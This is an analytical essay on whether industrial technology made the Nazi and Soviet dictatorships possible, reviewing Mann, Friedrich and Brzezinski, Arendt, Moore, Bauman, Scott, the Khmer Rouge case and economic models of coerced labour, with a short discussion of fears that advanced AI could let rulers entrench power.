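# Industrial technology, mass labour and dictatorship: the historical thesis and its application to AI

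## What the thesis claims

The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machine production and fossil energy that began in Britain around 1760. A second phase, from about 1870 to 1914, brought steel, electricity, chemicals and telecommunications. Industry spread to the rest of Europe, North America and Japan, and in the long run it made those countries richer than any society before them. It also equipped their governments, and by the 1930s Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had railways, radio networks, card indexes and labour camps on a scale no earlier ruler could have managed. This raises the question of how far industrial technology explains these regimes.

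Dictatorship, meaning rule by a person or small group whom the population cannot remove through elections or law, does not require machines. Most states in history have been dictatorships in this sense, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls democracies "blips in history" in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). The totalitarian regime, a dictatorship that tries to direct economic, social and private life as well as politics, appears to have been new in the twentieth century. Scholars dispute whether the category is useful. The essay *Stable totalitarianism* associates totalitarianism with the complete, enforced subservience of the whole populace. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, a newsletter from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people killed by such regimes at over 100 million in less than 100 years.

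The thesis has three steps:

1. Industrial technology raised the capacity of states to reach into the lives of their populations.
2. Some rulers used that capacity to extract labour and obedience from everyone, which older despots could not do.
3. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most economically and militarily useful work at least as well as people, may give rulers the same opportunity or a worse one. No such AI exists yet, so this step is a forecast.

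No standard text sets out all three. The nearest is Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* (Penguin Random House), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. *Democrats vs dictators*, Gibson's (2024) review of the book, reports Harari's view that ancient autocrats lacked the mass media to enforce their control, while the Soviet and Nazi regimes ruthlessly exploited newspapers and radio. Harari then asks how people can avoid repeating the mistakes of the Industrial Revolution. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* highlights his fear that AI could build a totalitarian regime able to prevent exposure of what it is doing. But Harari treats all this mainly as a problem of information and gives labour a minor place. He has also drawn a different parallel, easily confused with this one, about power between countries. He told the IMF (2024) that AI could be "a repeat of the Industrial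 Revolution, on steroids", because he worried that a few countries would lead and many would be far behind. That could happen even if no country became a dictatorship.

An anonymous blog post, *Does AI Make Totalitarianism More Likely?* (demonstrandom, 2026), comes about as close. It moves from Nazi radio and punched cards to the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, and then to AI, and lists "reduced dependence on broad human labor" among the factors that would favour authoritarian rule. It too leaves out forced labour, and it describes most totalitarian economies as dysfunctional, which fits badly with the idea that these regimes prospered from their workers' labour. The chain is therefore a composite. Its first step comes from historical sociology, its second from the study of dictatorship and forced labour, and its third from recent writing on AI. One can accept the first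 step and reject either of the others.

### What industry gave the state

The first step of the thesis uses terms from the sociologist Michael Mann. In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), he argues that people mean two different things when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory.

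Imperial China had a great deal of despotic power and little infrastructural power. The emperor in principle owned the whole country and could do as he wished with anyone in it, but his officials could not reach most of his subjects most of the time. Mann compares him to the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have her way, provided the person is at hand. A modern democracy has little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power. It can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, recall a mass of information about each citizen, and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day, but its leaders cannot openly kill their opponents or seize their property.

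Because the two powers vary independently, Mann distinguishes four types of state. Feudal states have little of either power. Imperial states have strong despotic power but weak infrastructural power. Bureaucratic states, which include today's capitalist democracies, have strong infrastructural power and little despotic power. Authoritarian states are strong in both, and he places Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union close to this type.

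The historical pattern Mann then finds supports step one of the thesis but fits step two poorly. Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with tremendous boosts from industrial societies, but despotic power has no trend. There were non-despotic states in early Mesopotamia, in Phoenicia and Greece, among medieval republics and in the modern world, and despotic states existed alongside them. Mann sums up this history as "oscillation, not development". If industry produced despotism, one would expect despotic power to have risen after 1760, when infrastructural power began to grow faster. Mann relied on well-known cases rather than measurement, and he warned that he was more tentative about industrial societies than about agrarian ones, so the finding is only a reason for doubt.

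Mann also links despotic and infrastructural power. He writes that the more rules a state can enforce, the more likely it is to hold despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal minorities, even in a democracy. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) builds on this, claiming that states can use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially in wartime, though it stresses that society can also exert this power over the state.

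Another difficulty with step one is that new techniques rarely stay with the state. Mann gives the example of writing, which temple scribes in Mesopotamian cities developed to keep accounts and which served imperial bureaucracies for many centuries. Then, around 1000 BC, alphabets and parchment made it available to traders, village priests and small city-states, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Techniques also move from private firms to the state. The Soviet Union's systems for communication, surveillance and accounting resembled ones that capitalist firms had pioneered in the West. Mann therefore traces the state's independence to its position rather than its tools. States do jobs that society needs, they serve several groups whom they can play off against one another, and they alone hold authority over a bounded territory from a single centre. These sources of independence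 all predate steam power. On his account, machines add to what organised groups can do, and politics determines which groups benefit.

### Four mechanisms and one that works against them

Industrial technology could have helped a dictator in four ways, and they are worth keeping apart because the evidence for each is different.

One is organising labour, including coerced labour, which is work obtained by force or the threat of it. In Mann's account, older armies could control people's everyday behaviour only near their supplies and along good routes, and they were relatively ineffective at penetrating peasant agriculture. Beyond those areas, a ruler could demand tribute and send a punitive expedition when it failed to arrive, but he could not direct a distant village's daily work. The thesis holds that railways, telegraphs and paperwork overcame much of this limitation, so that officials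 could count workers, move them, ration their food and set them quotas.

Machines also helped rulers watch people. demonstrandom gives the example of punched-card machines from IBM's German subsidiary, which the Nazi regime used to process census data and identify Jews and other targets faster. Machines helped rulers persuade people too. The same regime promoted a cheap radio set, the Volksempfänger, to carry its broadcasts into ordinary households. Finally, rulers used machines for force, in the form of weapons and the vehicles that bring them to a riot. Force also requires enforcers, the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders. They can refuse, and in the industrial age no ruler could do without them.

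Their ability to refuse gives them leverage, which works in the opposite direction. Ordinary people can win concessions when rulers need their work, taxes or military service, and an industrial economy needs a lot of all three. A railway strike can halt a whole country, unlike a work stoppage by peasants in one valley. Industry may therefore have strengthened both rulers and their subjects, which is one explanation of why democracy spread in the industrial age.

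Some writers expect AI to continue the existing pattern, with better cameras and better propaganda. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* instead argues that AI could increase the power of governments and elites while reducing their dependence on everyone else, through surveillance, production that needs less human labour, and autonomous weapons. If that is right, AI would strengthen the four mechanisms and remove the counterweight, which would justify the word "worse" in step three. The parallel with Stalin and Hitler would also fail in one important respect, since their regimes badly needed people to work and fight.

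### Cause, necessary condition or amplifier

"Technology made the dictatorships possible" can mean at least three things of very different strength.

On the strongest reading of the thesis, industrial technology made totalitarian regimes inevitable, or at least much more likely, whoever the politicians were. The deterministic version is false, since Britain industrialised first and kept its parliament, and the United States overtook Britain in output and kept its elections. The probabilistic version is still open. Refuting it would require showing that industrial countries were no more likely to become totalitarian than comparable countries without industry. This is hard to show because there are few cases and the countries differ in many ways besides industry.

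On a second reading, technology was necessary for such dictatorships but not enough to produce them. A single regime that directed the work and private life of a whole population without industrial tools would refute this claim. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, from 1975 to 1979, is the obvious candidate, since its rulers emptied the towns and forced people to grow rice and dig canals largely by hand. 80,000 Hours counts the genocide there among the crimes of totalitarian regimes. A defender would reply that the Khmer Rouge had factory-made rifles, trucks and radios. That reply is fair, but it shows that the claim is worth testing only if its supporters first name the technologies they mean. They must also avoid making the claim true by definition, as they would if they followed Friedrich and Brzezinski's *Totalitarian dictatorship and autocracy* (1965) in treating reliance on modern technology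 as part of what distinguishes such regimes from older autocracies.

The modest reading is that technology strengthened dictators who had come to power for other reasons. This reading would be weakened if regimes with the new tools extracted no more work and caught no more opponents than similar regimes without them, or if the opposition gained as much from the tools as the police did. I know of no one who claims that technology had no such effect, and the dispute is over how large it was.

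Comparing states in the Second World War, Mann argues that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some reach in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society as fully as Britain, where the government had to bargain. His argument is consistent with amplification, but it counts against the common assumption that dictators get more out of industrial technology than elected governments do.

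Warnings about AI can be read in the same three ways. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists AI-enabled global totalitarianism among the risks of AI and proposes export controls on critical hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found these remedies more worth reading than the warnings. They make most sense if AI is an amplifier that can be kept out of the wrong hands. When 80,000 Hours suggest that dictators could use AI to entrench their rule "perhaps indefinitely", the claim is closer to necessity, because a permanent dictatorship has never existed and AI might supply the condition that was missing. If AI takes away the leverage of ordinary people everywhere, it could itself cause dictatorship, and democracies would be as much at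 risk as other states.

### From the first factories to 1945

The year 1760 is a conventional starting date, since no single invention opened the period. Mann also begins there in his volume of *The Sources of Social Power* on the age between the Industrial Revolution and the First World War.

| Date | Industry and the reach of the state | Elections and regimes |
|---|---|---|
| About 1760 | Machine production begins to spread in Britain | Britain has a parliament, but few men can vote |
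| 1771 | Richard Arkwright sets up a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, one of the first factories | |
| 1830s and 1840s | Railways and the telegraph spread | Britain widens the vote in 1832; France adopts votes for all men in 1848 |
| 1867 to 1884 | The second phase of industrialisation begins, about 1870 | Britain extends the vote to many working men; the new German Empire elects its parliament by male suffrage from 1871 |
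| 1890s | Punched-card machines count the United States census; Russian heavy industry grows fast | New Zealand gives women the vote in 1893 |
| 1914 to 1918 | Industrial states fight the First World War with mass armies | The Bolsheviks seize power in Russia in 1917; Britain and Germany extend the vote to women in 1918, in Britain with a higher age limit |
| 1920s | Regular radio broadcasting begins | Mussolini takes office in Italy in 1922; Stalin has beaten his rivals by 1929 |
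| 1933 | The Volksempfänger goes on sale | Hitler becomes chancellor and abolishes competitive elections |
| 1945 | | Nazi Germany falls; Stalin's rule continues; French women vote for the first time |

Stalin gained sole power 158 years after Arkwright's mill was built, and Hitler took office four years later. For most of that time, voting rights were expanding, especially in industrial countries, and Germany had competitive elections until the Nazis ended them. Anyone who thinks that factories lead to totalitarian rule has to explain why the country with the most factories grew more democratic for so long.

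1771 is arguably the wrong starting point for measuring the delay. Russia industrialised late, and only about thirty-five years separate its boom of the 1890s from Stalin's victory. Broadcasting was little more than a decade old when Hitler came to power. If the technologies that mattered were radio, telephones and punched-card machines, the delay nearly disappears. But Britain and the United States had the same technologies in the same years and went on holding elections. The timing is therefore easy to reconcile with the claim that technology amplified dictatorship, harder to reconcile with the claim that technology caused it, and of little help in deciding whether technology was necessary for it.

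The table also contains a rival explanation, which is that war and economic crisis, rather than technology, led to these dictatorships. Both regimes emerged from the First World War, through revolution in Russia and defeat in Germany, and Hitler's support grew during the slump after 1929. However, industry contributed greatly to the scale of both the war and the slump.

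## How scholars have linked modern technology to dictatorship

The fullest argument that totalitarian rule depends on modern technology is in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), by the Harvard political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski. Friedrich alone updated the book in the 1960s. It covers Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe and China, with Fascist Italy as a borderline case. Friedrich and Brzezinski concluded that these were a new kind of regime, not old tyrannies on a larger scale. Most rival explanations give technology a smaller or quite different role.

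### Six features, four of them technological

Friedrich and Brzezinski defined totalitarian dictatorship by six features, which Palous, in *Totalitarianism and Authoritarianism*, sets out in full. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. an official ideology that covers every vital part of life and promises a perfect final state of mankind;
2. a single mass party, typically led by one man, with up to about a tenth of the population as members;
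3. a terroristic police that attacks arbitrarily chosen groups as well as real enemies, and exploits modern science, especially psychology;
4. a near-complete monopoly of mass communication, such as the press, radio and film;
5. a near-complete monopoly of effective weapons;
6. central direction of the entire economy.

They called these features a syndrome because the features support one another, and they held that no earlier autocracy had all of them. They described the monopolies of communication and weapons as technologically conditioned. According to Brooker, in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, they counted four features with a technological dimension. The other two of those four are presumably the police and the economy, since they traced ideology and party to mass democracy. They thought totalitarian movements had perverted democratic parties and their programmes.

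Scholars' reasons for linking modern technology to dictatorship are easy to infer. A government can silence its rivals more easily when news travels through a few printing works and transmitters. Citizens with hunting guns might once have fought an army on fairly equal terms, but they cannot do so against tanks and aircraft. A police force that watches millions of people needs files and telephones, and a planning office needs timely figures from thousands of factories.

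Friedrich admitted that parts of the syndrome were old. Turner (2023) recounts in *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"* that he granted Caesar a terroristic secret police and the Church an ideology. He argued that the syndrome was new mainly because its police, communications and weapons took forms that earlier rulers lacked the technology for. In *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969) call totalitarian dictatorship "the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society" and deny that it was a return to the absolute monarchies of the eighteenth century. Wielomski (2021) explains in *Istota totalitaryzmu*, a Polish reassessment of the book, that aristocratic elites governed those monarchies, whereas the new dictators claimed to express the will of the masses whom industry and population growth had brought together.

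However, technology distinguishes these regimes only from older autocracies, not from democracies that had the same equipment. Friedrich thought that modern weapons had made the right to bear arms meaningless in practice, but that applies in any industrial country. The other features on the list, above all the single party, the ideology and the terror, distinguish Stalin's government from Attlee's. Brooker notes that Friedrich and Brzezinski did not examine where totalitarian regimes came from. If they are right, technology was necessary for such regimes, but they give no reason to think it produced them.

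The later history of the Soviet Union is also a problem for them. Mass terror ended after Stalin's death in 1953, and Friedrich eventually dropped terror from the definition. The Soviet police of the 1960s killed far fewer people than the police of 1937, even though they had better equipment. Technology may have limited what the police could do, but it did not determine how much terror Soviet leaders ordered.

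Turner gives a less flattering reason why technology is so prominent in Friedrich's theory of totalitarianism. In the early 1930s Friedrich had defended the German president's rule by emergency decree, and he believed that every modern state needed officials with wide discretion. He therefore could not easily define totalitarianism by its lack of legal limits or elected control, and needed another way to distinguish it. His liberal rivals could reply that the new regimes were ordinary autocracies with modern equipment. Friedrich's motives help to explain why his definition of dictatorship leaves out consent and rights, but they do not show that he was wrong.

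The best-known definition of these dictatorships also has no entry for forced labour, so it gives only limited support to the view that they depended on mass labour. Wielomski finds the subject later in the book, where Friedrich and Brzezinski describe rapid industrialisation that relied partly on camp labour, and trade unions that the party had turned into a means of raising output.

### When technology itself is the tyrant

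Some Cold War philosophers and social critics, including Jacques Ellul, Herbert Marcuse and Günther Anders, went much further and denied that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend on the government using it. Caroline Ashcroft, a political theorist at Oxford, reconstructs their case in *‘Totalitarian’ Technologies and the Transformation of the Political World* (Blog of the APA, 2026). They used "technology" mainly for the practice of organising everything, including people, for efficiency and further expansion, and less for machines themselves. They thought this practice followed its own necessity, escaped human control and left less and less room for freedom. Anders concluded that political totalitarianism was only an effect and variant of the machine's tendency to subjugate the world. On this view, the same tendency that produced Hitler's and Stalin's regimes was also present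 in the Western democracies.

This claim failed as a forecast. Ashcroft, who thinks the critics are still worth reading, accepts that politics in technological societies has not given way to totalitarianism. One can defend the claim only by stretching the meaning of "totalitarianism". In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse counted "a non-terroristic economic-technical coordination" of society as totalitarian, in a passage quoted by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. That may be a fair criticism of conformity in the America of 1964, but a term that covers both America and Stalin's Soviet Union cannot help explain why only the Soviet Union sent millions of its people to labour camps.

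Lewis Mumford, an American critic whom Ashcroft places in the same group, distinguished more carefully between kinds of technology. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he contrasted large, centralised systems, which concentrate power at the top, with small-scale tools that farmers and craftsmen control themselves. He argued that both kinds had existed side by side since the first kingdoms of the Near East. The earliest authoritarian machines were made up of people, namely the drilled gangs that built pyramids and the armies that guarded them. Their great weakness was that their human parts could disobey, and Mumford thought automation was at last removing that weakness. He thus stated the worry about lost leverage some sixty years before current writers applied it to AI. However, his history weakens the link with industry, because in his account despots were organising mass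 labour several thousand years before the steam engine.

### Arendt's isolated masses

Hannah Arendt also appears on Ashcroft's list of critics, but in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she gives machines only a small role. She recognised only two fully totalitarian regimes, Germany from 1938 and the Soviet Union after 1929, and treated communist Eastern Europe as an extension of the Soviet regime. Her explanation begins with isolated people, who have lost their normal social ties and are easily recruited by a movement that offers them total belonging. In Brooker's summary of her argument, the crises of the early 1930s isolated people in Germany before Hitler took power. In the Soviet Union, where the dictatorship already existed, Stalin isolated people himself by destroying social classes and purging the party.

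Ideology then gives the movement a reason to organise the whole of life, and terror proceeds in stages. The secret police first destroy real opponents, then "objective enemies" such as Jews or supposed class enemies, and finally people chosen at random. Arendt saw the camps as laboratories in which the regime tested how far it could strip people of spontaneity. She thought them economically useless, which contradicts the idea that their purpose was to exploit labour. The material condition she stressed was a large population, since only a ruler with great masses of people to spare can kill on this scale. Technology plays a minor part in her account, as an element of the modern society that isolates people and as equipment for the police.

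Historians have never much liked Arendt's account of the origins of totalitarianism, and the German evidence gives them some reason. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, compared more than two hundred German towns and found that the Nazi party gained members faster where clubs and associations were denser. Arendt thought totalitarian movements drew on isolated people, who should have been scarcer in those towns. The study measures recruitment before 1933, so it doesn't test what she wrote about terror once the regime was in power.

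### Landlords, latecomers and the price of machinery

In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), the American sociologist Barrington Moore argued that events in the countryside were decisive in whether industrialising countries became democracies or dictatorships. He examined which classes formed alliances as farming countries became industrial. In England, France and the United States, a strong commercial middle class helped break or absorb the old landed order, and parliamentary democracy followed. In Germany and Japan, that class was weaker and joined the landowners under a strong state, which industrialised the country from above. Moore saw fascism as the eventual outcome of this alliance. In Russia and China, the middle class was weaker still, and peasant revolutions destroyed the old order and opened the way to communism.

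Much in this scheme depends on how landowners obtained labour. Some responded to growing markets by hiring workers or letting land to commercial tenants. Others used force to keep peasants at work on their estates, a system Moore called labour-repressive. These landowners needed a state that could put down unrest, and they had good reason to fear giving peasants the vote. Coerced labour thus comes early in Moore's account, as one of the causes of dictatorship, whereas Friedrich and Brzezinski's account starts with dictators acquiring the tools. Industry matters to Moore because it enriched some classes and threatened others, and specific machines such as radios hardly matter.

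Moore's theory explains why Germany was prone to dictatorship better than it explains why dictatorship came when it did. The classic sign of the alliance between landowners and heavy industry is the tariff of 1879, with which Bismarck satisfied both. Hitler took office 54 years later, after a lost war, a revolution and a slump.

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who sat on the committee for Friedrich's 1953 conference on totalitarianism, argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that a country which industrialises late can borrow at once the methods that others took generations to develop. But the most advanced methods require large plants and a great deal of capital, which private savers in a poor country cannot provide. In Germany the big banks provided it. In Russia, which was poorer, the state raised the money in the 1890s by taxing a mostly peasant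 population. On this theory, the further behind a country starts, the larger its factories, the more it relies on banks or the state, and the greater the pressure on what people can consume.

In Gerschenkron's account, technology strengthens the state because it is expensive. This helps explain the timing, because Britain began industrialising with small mills and private savings and did not need a government that could force investment on the population. Gerschenkron also noticed that reliable factory workers were scarce in backward countries, so employers there had a reason to buy labour-saving machinery even though wages were low.

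He described the Soviet government as a product of Russian backwardness. His theory explains why a state might direct investment, but without further argument it doesn't explain one-party rule or mass terror. Sweden also industrialised late and fast, and it became a democracy. In the Russian case, peasant discontent, the First World War and Bolshevik doctrine have to explain much of the rest.

### Files, maps and plans

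Zygmunt Bauman focused on offices more than factories. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the Polish-born sociologist argued that the murder of the European Jews depended on the ordinary modern skill of dividing a large task into small ones. One official drafts the legal definition of a Jew, another compiles a list, and a third finds a free slot in the railway timetable. Each can judge his work by whether it is correct and on time, and few have to watch anyone die. Bauman added that modern states had learned to treat society as a garden to be designed and weeded. He considered modern civilisation a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust.

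The most important technology in Bauman's account is administrative procedure, which physical machines extend. But German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews, often close to the victims' homes and at a range where the killers saw exactly what they were doing. Distance and paperwork cannot explain how those men were able to do it. Rwanda in 1994 is even harder to explain this way. Killers there, many of them with machetes and clubs, murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. A defender of Bauman could answer that Rwanda had a dense local administration and identity cards that stated each holder's ethnic group. That is a good answer, but it supports only the part of the theory about bureaucracy and means abandoning the part about distance.

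James Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist, shared Bauman's interest in planners but asked why their schemes so often failed. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) covers Soviet collective farms and the villages into which Tanzania forced its farmers in the 1970s, among other cases. Scott thought that the worst disasters required four conditions together: a society that officials could read through surnames, maps, registers and standard measures; a faith in scientific planning that he called high modernism; a state willing to use force; and a population too weak to resist. Technology helps officials read society and inspires high modernism. The state's willingness to use force has separate causes, and war, revolution and economic collapse often weaken people's ability to resist.

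Much of what makes a society readable to its rulers is also older than industry. Clerks drew up land surveys and population registers with pen and paper long before punched-card machines. Scott's explanation of failure is more damaging to the thesis. He argues that planners lacked the practical knowledge that the people they commanded had, and could not replace it with instructions. Soviet collective farms made it easier for officials to seize grain, but they were bad at growing it. A ruler may therefore be able to put millions of people to work where he wants them and still get poor work out of them.

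### Bargaining and evasion under Stalin

These theories mostly describe dictatorship from the top. In the 1970s, social historians began to study how Soviet citizens had lived, and found much less order than the word "totalitarian" suggests. Sheila Fitzpatrick's *Everyday Stalinism* (1999) describes townspeople who got food and housing through friends and patrons, hid awkward facts about their families, and sent officials many petitions and denunciations. In *Stalin's Peasants* (1994), she shows collective farmers deliberately working slowly or leaving for the towns.

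Stephen Kotkin's *Magnetic Mountain* (1995) is a study of Magnitogorsk, a steel city that the Soviet regime began to build on empty steppe in 1929. Kotkin describes workers who came and went in enormous numbers. Managers had production targets to meet and too few workers, so they often overlooked offences they were required to punish. This shortage of labour gave workers some leverage even under Stalin, though only as individuals and not as a movement. Kotkin thought that people learned to "speak Bolshevik" because it got them what they needed, rather than spending their lives resisting, and that many of them also believed at least part of what they said.

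Research on Germany sometimes gives a similar picture. Brooker cites William Allen's study of one German town, where local Nazis could make people attend meetings and pretend to be enthusiastic, in what was largely "a mutually agreed charade".

Friedrich and Brzezinski's theory can account for some of this evasion, because it allowed for "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where a person could stay aloof. But the historians also found evasion at the centre of the system, including in the factories where planning should have worked best. This weakens the claim that the new tools delivered total control, but it does not show that the tools made no difference. The Soviet government shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, even though it could not keep steelworkers in their jobs.

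### Mass labour before industry

Mass coerced labour does not require an industrial economy. The Inca empire had no iron tools or wheeled transport and kept its accounts on knotted strings, yet it drew labour from households along thousands of kilometres of the Andes and resettled whole communities far from their homes. Peter the Great conscripted tens of thousands of peasants to build St Petersburg in the early eighteenth century. Palous cites the historian Karl Wittfogel, who described ancient "hydraulic" societies, states that depended on large irrigation works to survive.

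Mann's point that older rulers could not direct a distant village's daily work probably holds for most of these states. The Incas fit this pattern less well, though much of the evidence comes from Spanish chroniclers, who may have made the empire look more orderly than it was. Brooker reports that scholars have applied the label "totalitarian" to more than a dozen regimes from before the twentieth century. It is sounder to conclude only that industry cannot explain why rulers could coerce labour on a large scale, but may explain how they came to supervise it every day.

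### Cambodia as a test

Cambodia is such a hard case because its rulers supervised people's daily lives. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that had won a civil war, took Phnom Penh in April 1975 and drove some two million people out within days, most on foot. They abolished money, markets and private property, and put almost the entire population into rural cooperatives. Local cadres decided when people worked, what they ate and often whom they married. By 1977 most families had to eat in communal kitchens. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died in less than four years, out of just under 8 million. The historian Ben Kiernan, in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), judged that this government, despite its economic underdevelopment, probably had more power over its citizens than any other state in history.

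Friedrich and Brzezinski named the technologies they had in mind, so each can be checked against the case of the Khmer Rouge. The Khmer Rouge had a monopoly of modern weapons, most of which came from abroad. They also controlled communication, chiefly by shutting down the post, the telephones and the independent press and by stopping people from travelling. They had a radio station, but most villagers learned what the regime wanted at compulsory meetings.

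The central prison in Phnom Penh kept photographs and typed confessions, much as a modern police force would. In the countryside, militiamen and child informers watched people, and executioners often used hoes to save bullets. The leaders also enforced an economic plan with a target of three tonnes of rice per hectare, though they had nothing like the statistics needed to run it, and people starved.

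Of the four technological features, only the monopoly of weapons clearly depended on industrial products in Cambodia. The country is therefore a counterexample to any claim that a ruler needs mass media, telephones and data processing to direct the work and private life of a whole population.

Its defenders can reply that control was uneven. Michael Vickery, in *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984), found large differences between regions, and the leadership had to purge its regional commanders to get its way. But Fitzpatrick and Kotkin found unevenness in the Soviet Union too, so this argument would also weaken the case for keeping that country in the category. Defenders can also say that the regime did not last. However, it fell to a Vietnamese invasion that it had provoked, and Nazi Germany, which lasted twelve years, also fell to foreign armies.

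A more promising reply is that the Khmer Rouge relied on the industrial power of other countries. China provided weapons and advisers, and bombing and civil war had shattered Cambodian society before the regime took over. This helps explain how the Khmer Rouge won and kept power, but the regime still lacked telephones.

The best reply is that guards and meetings were enough to control 8 million people whom the regime had turned into rice farmers and canal diggers, but no one has shown that they would be enough for the Soviet Union, which had about 160 million inhabitants in 1937 and wanted steel, tanks and engineers. A ruler who needs those things has to let people live in cities, learn skills and travel, so he needs other ways to control them. The claim that control requires modern technology can survive if it is limited to dictatorships that also want to run a modern economy and army. The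 narrower claim explains less about control in general, and the need for modern technology then comes largely from what the dictator wants to produce.

### The concept of totalitarianism since 2020

By the 1960s and 1970s, critics were complaining that the concept of totalitarianism served Cold War policy by equating the Soviet Union with Nazi Germany. Others thought it too narrow to be scientifically useful. Palous quotes the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, who saw little gain in a term so specific that it "merely replaces one or two proper names".

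Scholars now disagree about whether the concept of totalitarianism is useful. Roberts (2020), in *Totalitarianism*, reports that specialists have largely rejected the picture of total domination from above, because research showed how chaotic these regimes were. Michael Geyer and Fitzpatrick called their comparison of Stalinism and Nazism *Beyond Totalitarianism*, and worried that the concept had led scholars to exaggerate what the two had in common. Richard Overy, who has also compared the two dictatorships, dismissed the concept as a "political-science fantasy". Roberts wants to keep the word but redefine it as an aspiration that no regime could fully realise. His definition centres on the mobilisation of the population, along with a tendency to spin out of control.

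Wielomski concedes less. He argues that Friedrich and Brzezinski offered an ideal type, a model drawn from several cases that need not match any of them exactly, so differences between Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union do not refute it. That is right, but a model that no mismatch can count against is hard to test, and the claim that technology is necessary needs a testable model.

Roberts's version fits more easily with the research on everyday life. If totalitarianism is something rulers attempt, they can attempt it with hoes or with computers, and the question about technology becomes how far better tools help them get. He also asks whether a concept so closely tied to fascism and Stalinism can help explain government surveillance through social media and the internet, or is more likely to mislead.

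## When industry makes forced labour profitable

Coerced labour existed before industry, but industry could have made it more or less profitable. Economists have worked out when an employer gains more from force than from wages. This depends on how scarce workers are, what their output sells for, how easily they can leave and how much care the job needs.

### Why free land can produce serfs

The economist Evsey Domar argued that slavery tends to arise where labour is scarce and expensive. His 1969 paper, *The Causes of Slavery*, began with a puzzle from Russian history. Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a hundred years later, although conquest had given them more land to farm. A journal published the paper in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*.

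To illustrate Domar's reasoning with invented numbers, suppose good land is free to anyone, and a family farming alone grows 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 50 to live. To hire the family, a landowner must offer about 100 sacks, because the family can grow that much by itself, so he earns nothing. Giving landowners legal title to all the land helps them very little, since those short of workers will outbid one another until pay is close to 100 sacks again. If the government forbids peasants to move, the bidding stops, and the landowner can leave the family 50 sacks and keep the rest. Domar concluded that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously".

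Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for 50 of the 103 years after 1492. Taxes could not pay for its armies, so it gave its soldiers estates to support them. From 1552 it conquered the Volga valley, and peasants left the central estates for better soil there. This left the soldiers with too few people to work their land, so they pressed the government to stop peasants from leaving.

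Population growth has the opposite effect. Once land is scarce, an extra worker adds little more output than he consumes, so a free labourer costs hardly more than a serf, and the landowner can live on rent without forcing anyone to work.

Domar also argued that a slaveholder would choose to free his slaves only if a free worker's extra output were worth more than the extra cost of paying him a free man's wage. Technical progress tends to raise both, so machines will not necessarily make slavery unprofitable.

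The theory leaves out politics, as Domar admitted. The American North had plenty of land and mostly family farms, because no government there created a class of landlords and tied workers to them. The theory has more trouble explaining the effects of the Black Death, which killed at least a third of England's population after 1348 and left plenty of land for the survivors, yet serfdom declined. Domar wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but legal wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400. He could then only suggest that landowners failed to agree on a policy, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

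### Guns, effort and wages

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that helps to explain both Russia and England. It has one employer and one worker, who act in this order:

1. The employer decides how much to spend on coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this "guns" and write it as *g*, but it includes guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts.
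2. He offers a contract, with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
3. The worker accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she gets her outside option *u*, which is what she could have elsewhere, minus *g*, the harm he can do her before she escapes.
4. If she accepts, she chooses her effort *a*, measured as the probability that the work succeeds. Effort costs her *c(a)*, which rises more and more steeply.

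The employer sees whether the work succeeded but not how hard she tried. She owns nothing, so he cannot fine her. His best contract pays her only after success and punishes her only after failure. The wage he must then pay for success is

*c(a) + (1 − a)c′(a) + u − g*

where *c′(a)* is the cost to her of a little more effort. Each unit of guns therefore reduces this wage by one unit. The employer pays the wage with probability *a*, so a unit of guns saves him *a* on average, and he goes on buying guns until the next unit costs that much. If the work succeeds three times in ten, another unit of guns is worth 0.3 to him. If it succeeds nine times in ten, it is worth 0.9. Employers who want hard work thus have more reason to use force. Force in turn makes success cheaper to reward, so they demand more effort.

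In the model, the link between coercion and effort leads an employer to use less force on workers who have somewhere better to go. These workers are expensive to motivate, so he settles for less effort from them, which makes force less useful to him. A coerced worker is also worse off with a more productive employer, whereas in an ordinary labour market she would usually gain.

The historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that slavery in the American South was productive and perhaps efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that coercion raises effort but deny that this makes it efficient. In their model, each unit of guns makes the worker worse off by a full unit. The employer has to pay for the guns and saves on wages only when the work succeeds, so the worker always loses more than the employer gains.

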